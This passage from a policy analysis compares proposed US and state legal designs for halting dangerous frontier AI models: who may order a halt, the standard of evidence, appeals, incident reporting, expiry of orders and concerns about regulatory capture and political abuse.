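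Anthropic also circulated a draft federal bill built on the same idea. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model and would bar any other agency from suspending one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. If such a law had applied to the June dispute, Commerce might have had to convince a judge before Fable 5 went offline, so Anthropic had an interest in proposing it.

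The choice depends on how much harm could occur while a court is deciding. Let S be the cost of halting the model until the ruling, p the chance that officials are right about the danger, k the chance that a real danger causes a disaster before the ruling, and H the harm it would do. Halting at once costs less on average when

S < p × k × H.

Suppose p is 0.5 and k is 0.05. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, an immediate halt makes sense only if the halt costs less than $25 million. For a $100 billion disaster, the limit rises to $2.5 billion. Immediate orders are therefore best suited to the largest threats, while for smaller ones it is better to require a judge's approval first.

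The gap between the two designs is smaller than it looks, because a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, sometimes without hearing the other side, which reduces k. The calculation also omits the harm a dishonest official could do with an immediate power, which is a large part of the case for involving a judge.

### The bills in Congress

Three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released it as a discussion draft on 2 December. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and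 CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require a licence before any release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, requires incident reports and independent audits but sets no binding federal safety standards. It lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Trahan has since revised the bill to let states keep stricter laws.

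The next table draws on summaries by sponsors and journalists, and a dash marks a detail that they leave out.

| | California's report | Anthropic's letter | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | State officials | A court, at the attorney general's request | The Commerce Secretary and CAISI | A Commerce regulator | The Commerce Secretary |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Near-term risk of catastrophe | Unacceptable danger; for emergency orders, serious and immediate danger | Any release of an advanced model | Imminent catastrophic risk |
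| What they may order | A halt, or something milder if enough | A pause in release, internal use or development | A halt, a block on release or limits on capability growth | Refusal of a licence | Suspension or limits |
| Evidence needed | Compelling evidence | An evaluator's finding, weighed by the court | Tests against government standards | Independent verification | — |
| Appeal | In court, after the order takes effect | The court rules first | "Due process" | — | — |
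| What ends it | The imminent danger passes | The court decides | — | Approval | — |
| Penalty | — | Contempt of court, as for any court order | Civil penalties | — | — |

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, and would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed two days before the bill appeared, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not cover that attack, for much the same reason that the EU's powers might not.

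The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review new models before release. According to MeriTalk, the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

### Protection for companies that report early

None of these designs clearly offers leniency to a company that reports its own incident. The EU fines developers only for intentional or negligent breaches, so a developer that did not know about an incident may escape a fine, though one that never searched its logs might count as negligent. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a developer's binding commitments when setting a fine, which rewards cooperation after an investigation begins more than an early report.

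EU law requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but Regnier said that a report must also be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures the company plans to take. These requirements can conflict. OpenAI said it delayed telling Australia about the Medicare breach partly because it wanted to understand the facts. A rule that allowed a brief first notice and a fuller report later would remove that excuse.

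The October requirement might make companies more cautious about reporting. Anthropic reported the visa applications itself, and officials then told it to compensate those affected. The request was reasonable, but other companies could see that disclosure brought a public demand and no stated protection. Under the SAFE AI Act, developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so an early report could help a plaintiff. Of the proposals discussed so far, Australia's plan to shield companies that report promptly comes closest to the assurance Pauly recommends.

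The American designs mostly try to make disclosure depend less on the company. Anthropic's draft bill would require outside evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside a company, where they could see an incident as it happened. These designs work only if the evaluators have enough access. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the access rules in Anthropic's draft were underdeveloped and raised constitutional problems over searches.

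### What proof would be enough

Several of the proposals set a minimum size for the harm but not a minimum likelihood. Anthropic's draft uses almost the same figures as the FRONTIER Act and also requires the harm to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has come near that scale. A judge could still halt a model that had not hurt anyone, because the test concerns future risk.

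It is unclear how high the risk would have to be. A 1 per cent chance of killing 5,000 people has the same expected death toll as 50 certain deaths, but judges might disagree about whether it is an imminent risk. California's phrase "compelling evidence" sets a demanding standard of proof for officials but does not settle this question either.

The designs also differ in what happens when a test is inconclusive. Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, the result could keep a model off the market because the developer needs approval, whereas a halting power leaves the model in use because officials have to justify intervening. Since no test can show that a dangerous capability is absent, a licensing law needs to specify how much remaining risk is acceptable. Otherwise, officials could refuse any capable model indefinitely.

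### How an order would end

California's plan has the clearest rule for ending an order, but the rule is hard to apply to a capability that stays in the model. A model that can break into power stations today will still be able to do so next month. The danger would pass only if the developer built better safeguards, others repaired the flaws that the model exploits, or officials changed their minds about the original evidence. A good order would specify which of these changes would end it.

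An expiry date would avoid some of the difficulty. A federal restraining order that a judge issues without hearing the other side lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to more time. Officials then have to return with evidence, and the developer does not have to prove that the danger is gone. The American AI Security Act's review deadline works similarly. But a dangerous model could return because an agency was short of staff, so the law would need to fund the reviewers properly.

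### Regulatory capture and political orders

David Sacks, the presidential adviser who defended the June order, calls Amodei's plan for mandatory audits and a government power to block models "regulatory capture", in which large companies write rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that big laboratories can absorb such fixed costs, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

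One reply is that the bills set thresholds. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the FRONTIER Act's annual audits apply to developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A company at the spending threshold would spend an average of about $330 million a year. If audits and reports cost it a hypothetical $10 million a year, they would add about 3 per cent to that spending.

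Sacks still has a point about customised models. Under the FRONTIER Act, any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to file some reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says this total includes the original training run and later substantial modifications, so a small firm that substantially modified a very large open model might have to report. Raising the threshold would spare such firms but might also exempt some dangerous models, and safety advocates worry especially about small models that anyone can download and alter.

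The other main fear is that officials would use a power to order a halt against companies they dislike. According to Techdirt, a federal court in California ruled in August that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic, including by designating it a supply-chain risk, and had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. Bullock acknowledged that emergency powers are the easiest part of such a bill for a president to abuse, and that someone who distrusted the executive might reasonably weaken them.

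The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that Anthropic seemed to worry more about enforcement against itself than about the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. He also objected that the company's draft bill would override important state laws in exchange for little enforcement.

A stronger reply to the fear of abuse is that officials can already act without a new law. In June they halted Fable 5 without any AI statute. A statute that required evidence, a judge and an expiry date would constrain them more, provided it also stopped them from using export law to avoid its limits. Anthropic's draft appears to attempt this.

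The president could also veto any of the bills. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three current versions with a Republican sponsor. Most of its provisions would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately.
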